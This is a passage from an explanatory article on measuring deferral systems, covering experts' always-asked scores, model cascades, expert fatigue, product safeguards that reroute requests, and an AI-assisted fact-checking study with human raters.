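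On questions that the person and the model would each probably have got wrong alone, the teams were 4.6 points more accurate than a system that always chose whichever of the two was more likely to be right. People who were especially good at working with the model did better than a perfect rejector could have, by an estimated 7.0 points, although the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 13.5. A deferring system can't beat a perfect rejector, because it only chooses between two existing answers, while a conversation can lead to a third.

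## Can the expert be given a separate score too?

A hospital may want to know how good its radiologist is, for instance before deciding whether to defer more scans. The expert's deferred-case score, e, is a poor guide because it depends on which cases the rejector sends. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 scans, 800 ordinary and 200 hard.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accuracy on ordinary scans | 95% | 90% |
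| Radiologist's accuracy on hard scans | 75% | 65% |
| Scans deferred | 200 hard | 160 ordinary, 40 hard |
| Deferred-case score, e | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Score if asked about all 1,000 scans | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The first radiologist is better on both kinds of scan but scores ten points lower on deferred cases because the first hospital's rejector sends only hard scans.

The last row is the expert's equivalent of the counterfactual score. Call it the *always-asked score*, φ, the mean score the expert would have had if the system had deferred every case. If g = E[V | R = 0] is the expert's mean score on the cases the classifier kept, then

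φ = E[V] = c·g + (1 − c)·e.

Subtracting φ from the system score cancels the deferred cases and leaves

σ − φ = c·(a − g).

This is the gain from letting the classifier take some of the expert's cases. It is the relevant comparison for a hospital whose radiologists used to read every case. A hospital that would otherwise automate every case would use σ − ψ instead.

Rejectors often defer cases that are hard for everyone, which puts e below φ, as it did for the annotator in Mozannar and Sontag's experiment with photographs. A rejector that takes the expert's strengths into account can put e above φ. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) created ten synthetic experts for sorting images into ten classes. Each expert is always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, so φ is about 0.80, but e would be 1 if the rejector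 deferred only images from the eight classes and 0 if it deferred only images from the other two. Ramgolam et al. plot the experts' accuracy after deferral against their accuracy alone, which shows how much of e comes from the choice of cases.

### Measuring the always-asked score

The simplest method is to give the expert a random sample of the cases the classifier kept. If the radiologist reads 100 of these scans and is right on about 90, the 95% margin of error for g is about six percentage points. The hospital pays for 100 readings it didn't otherwise need. It should mix these scans in with the deferred ones without marking them, since a radiologist who knows a scan is a test may read it more carefully.

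An evaluator who has only the deferred cases can use the estimators from earlier with the two groups exchanged. Let ν(x) be the expert's mean score on deferred cases with input x. The doubly robust estimate of φ is then

(1/n) Σ [ ν̂(xᵢ) + Rᵢ/π̂(xᵢ) · (Vᵢ − ν̂(xᵢ)) ].

Positivity now requires that the system defer every kind of case at least some of the time, meaning π(x) ≥ ε for every x. To estimate both ψ and φ this way, the evaluator needs π(x) to be between ε and 1 − ε for every x. A fixed threshold rules out both estimates.

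It may be possible to predict an expert's answers from a few examples. Ramgolam and colleagues trained a model to predict whether each expert would be right, using as few as 20 labelled images per expert. They then used its predictions to train a deferring system. As they added examples, the system's accuracy rapidly approached that of one trained on the experts' complete answers. Averaging such predictions over all cases would give an estimate of φ. However, a synthetic expert whose mistakes depend only on the class of the image is much easier to predict than a person.

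All of these methods also assume that the expert's answer to one case doesn't depend on the other cases. That holds if the expert is another trained model, but it may not hold for a person, as the experiment with galaxy images showed.

### When the expert is another model

In a *cascade*, a small model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a larger one. Choe and colleagues treat a two-stage cascade as two abstaining classifiers with opposite deferral rules. The small model abstains on a case x with probability π(x), and the large model abstains on it with probability 1 − π(x). A single random draw decides for both, so exactly one of them answers. Each model's counterfactual score (ψ for the small model, φ for the large one) is the score the cascade would have had if it had used only that model.

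The owner of a cascade can run both models on every labelled case and fill in all four cells. The small model has normally already answered the cases it passes on, so the only extra work is running the large model on the easy cases. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions.

| Correct answers | 700 questions the small model kept | 300 it passed on | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 644 (92%) | 150 (50%) | 794 (79.4%) |
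| Large model | 658 (94%) | 240 (80%) | 898 (89.8%) |
| Cascade | 644 (92%) | 240 (80%) | 884 (88.4%) |

In ordinary use, the recorded accuracy would be 92% for the small model on its questions and 80% for the large model on its own. The large model is more accurate on both sets of questions, even though its recorded accuracy is lower. The cascade is nine points more accurate than the small model alone and 1.4 points less accurate than the large model alone. If the large model costs ten times as much per question as the small one, the cascade costs 4,000 units instead of 10,000, and many companies would accept slightly lower accuracy for that saving.

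Choe and colleagues point out that the same approach works with more than two stages. Suppose the first model passes on half of the questions of a certain kind, and the second passes on 40% of those it receives. The third model answers a fifth of these questions, so an outside evaluator estimating the score it would get if it were always asked would count each of its answers five times.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has separate AI classifiers that flag dangerous requests and route them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In the terms used here, the classifiers are the rejector and Opus 4.8 is the expert, although it is the weaker model. Since the purpose is safety, lower accuracy on the rerouted requests would not mean that the rejector had failed.

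A published score for such a product could be either a counterfactual score or a system score. Fable 5 is the safeguarded public version of the model Mythos 5. In its results on malicious attacks against AI agents, Anthropic describes the performance of Mythos 5 "(and by extension Fable 5)". This wording suggests that Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and assumed the results would also hold for Fable 5. If so, those scores include no answers from Opus 4.8.

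Outside testers could not easily get such a score. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. Even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. This is harder than ordinary black-box evaluation, where the evaluator at least knows which cases the system deferred.

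Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about computer security, and the stronger model would get 80% of any group of them right. The safeguards refuse 10 questions and send 30 to a weaker model that gets half of them right. The tester counts 48 correct answers from the stronger model on the remaining 60 questions and 15 from the weaker model, for a total of 63. A customer deciding whether to buy the product needs the 63%, while someone assessing how dangerous the stronger model would be without its safeguards needs the 80%.

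### People who know that a case was deferred

A person's accuracy can depend on what the AI tells them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using images from wildlife conservation. They varied whether they told people that the AI had deferred an image to them, and whether they showed them the AI's prediction. People were significantly more accurate when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction.

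In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues report that accuracy and satisfaction both improved when an AI delegated cases to the 196 participants in their experiment, whether or not the participants knew about the delegation. The researchers attribute this to participants' increased belief in their own ability to do the task.

The two studies differ on whether knowing about the deferral matters, and the effect may well depend on the task and the wording. But both give reason to doubt that a radiologist's accuracy will stay the same once the software arrives. A hospital that wants to know e should measure it while its radiologists see the same on-screen messages they will see in use.

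### Tired experts, simulated and real

The number of cases the system defers can also affect the expert. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, only deferred cases tire the expert. The table shows the average of their formula over the cases deferred to the previous section's example expert in a session of 100 cases.

| Cases handed to the expert | Expert's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 |
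| 50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.81 |

The simulated expert's always-asked score is 0.81, but its deferred-case score is 0.97 if the system defers 20 cases. The expert is equally accurate on every type of case, so this difference comes only from the workload.

When the expert's accuracy depends on the workload, the earlier formula for σ − φ needs another term. Let e₁ be the score the expert would have had on the deferred cases while also answering all the others. Then

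σ − φ = c·(a − g) + (1 − c)·(e − e₁).

The first term is the gain from giving cases to the classifier, and the second is the gain from having a less tired expert. Suppose a classifier is right on 85% of cases and the system defers 20 of the 100 at random. The system scores 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.87, above the classifier's 0.85 and the expert's 0.81. Each term contributes half of the six-point gain over the expert. So when people tire, a system can outscore both the classifier and the expert without any skill in choosing which cases to defer.

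This fits Zhang and colleagues' results. When their simulated experts stayed accurate throughout, the deferring systems no longer beat both the AI and the person at intermediate coverages.

Their method tracks how many cases the expert has already answered. They compared it with four methods that don't, measuring average accuracy over all coverages on photographs in 100 classes. When every method was trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, theirs beat the best alternative by 0.8 points for experts who stayed accurate, 3.8 for those with normal fatigue and 5.0 for those who tired rapidly. This is good evidence that tracking workload helps if people tire in the way the formula describes.

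All of these experts are simulated, including those in the part of the paper headed "Real-world Human Studies". For that test, Zhang and colleagues used an older study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. They simulated an expert with a similar decline and tested it on images of colon tissue.

Mou and colleagues came closer to real behaviour by using the records of the 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR10H photographs. Each person labelled 200 photographs in sequence. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves for only 18 people (0.7%), although nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks.

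The researchers chose three of the 18 and trained a rejector to follow each person's changing accuracy. The training used simulated answers, but one of the tests replayed the annotators' actual answers.

| Annotator | System with ordinary rejector | System with drift-tracking rejector | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 87.7% | 91.5% | 3.8 (1.7 to 6.0) |
| 1004 | 89.0% | 90.8% | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.3) |
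| 54 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 0.8 (−0.3 to 1.9) |

This test is easier than real use because Mou and colleagues calculated each person's accuracy curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed. The rejector therefore had advance information about when that person's attention would lapse. Annotator 1004, for instance, had a sudden drop around the hundredth photograph and then recovered, and there is little reason to expect a drop at the same point in another session. A version of the rejector without information about the annotator's recent answers did about as well, which suggests that most of the gain came from the advance information about the timing of lapses.

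The replay also uses real answers from people who labelled every photograph. They might have tired more slowly if the system had given them only some of the photographs.

In live use, the system can learn whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers. Suppose a radiologist makes many errors for an hour and the rejector responds by keeping every scan. The system then gets no new readings from the radiologist, so its estimate of the radiologist's accuracy stays low for the rest of the day. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check the expert's accuracy.

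### An AI rater and a crowd of people

People who supervise AI systems face the same division of work. *Amplified oversight* means using AI to help people judge the output of AI systems, including systems that may be better than people at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether a chatbot's sentence was factually accurate.

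The researchers used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the true label. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that agreed with that verdict.

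The AI rater decided every sentence where its confidence was above 0.62, and people recruited online decided the other 280. In the first experiment, 475 people rated sentences from the whole set without help, averaging 5.5 ratings per sentence, so the researchers could fill in all four cells. The table's figures for the kept sentences are calculated from the published ones.

| Accuracy | 1,638 sentences the AI kept | 280 passed to people | All 1,918 |
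|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, majority vote | about 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| System | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The AI rater's counterfactual score is 87.7%, and the people's always-asked score is 80.6%. People are ten points less accurate than the AI on the sentences it kept and nearly 11 points more accurate on the 280 it passed to them. Both are less accurate on those 280 than on the rest, but the AI's accuracy falls much further. Because the 280 sentences are only 15% of the total, the system is 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone.

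People's measured accuracy depends on how the researchers combined their ratings. A single person was right on 75.1% of all the sentences, while the majority vote was right on 80.6%. "The expert" in the table is the majority vote of five or six people, so a company that could pay for only one rating per sentence would get a less accurate expert.

There are two reasons to treat the 89.3% with some caution. First, Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it gave one of the highest accuracies on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. Second, the people in this experiment rated sentences of every level of difficulty, and the system's score is based on the assumption that they would have done equally well if they had seen only the hard ones.

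### Giving the expert help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI rater could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. Participants saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower, so their caseload was closer to what people would receive in a real deferring system. The table shows individual participants' accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences. The 45% figure is calculated from the others in its row.

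| What people saw | All 280 | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts tended to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This second kind of help was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. That is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group. If none of them worked, at least one result this strong would appear by chance in roughly one in five such experiments.

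A follow-up experiment gave the search results and quotations to 264 people. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which raised the system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But everyone who had taken part before could join this experiment, so these people had more practice than the original unassisted group. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may partly explain the high accuracy.

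A later round of experiments supports that explanation. The raters came from the same pool throughout, but their always-asked score, the share of all the sentences that individuals got right without help, rose from 75.1% in the first experiment to 82.7%. The system reached 90.3%. Seeing the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made people less accurate than having no help.

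The best form of help therefore depends on how skilled the raters are, and a score from one round may not apply to the next. A classifier is similarly shaped by its expert during training, but the effect on the expert continues after training is over. The researchers also offered to double the hourly pay of people who reached 80% accuracy, but unassisted accuracy on the deferred sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could easily be chance.

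The sentences date from late 2023 and early 2024, and the AI rater is based on a model now far behind the best. People would probably do better than a stronger rater on fewer sentences. A stronger rater would also make the scores harder to calculate, because the true labels in this study came from trained human raters. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves. If an AI rater became more accurate than the people who supply the labels, some of its correct verdicts would count as mistakes, and people who made the same mistakes as the labellers would get credit for them.
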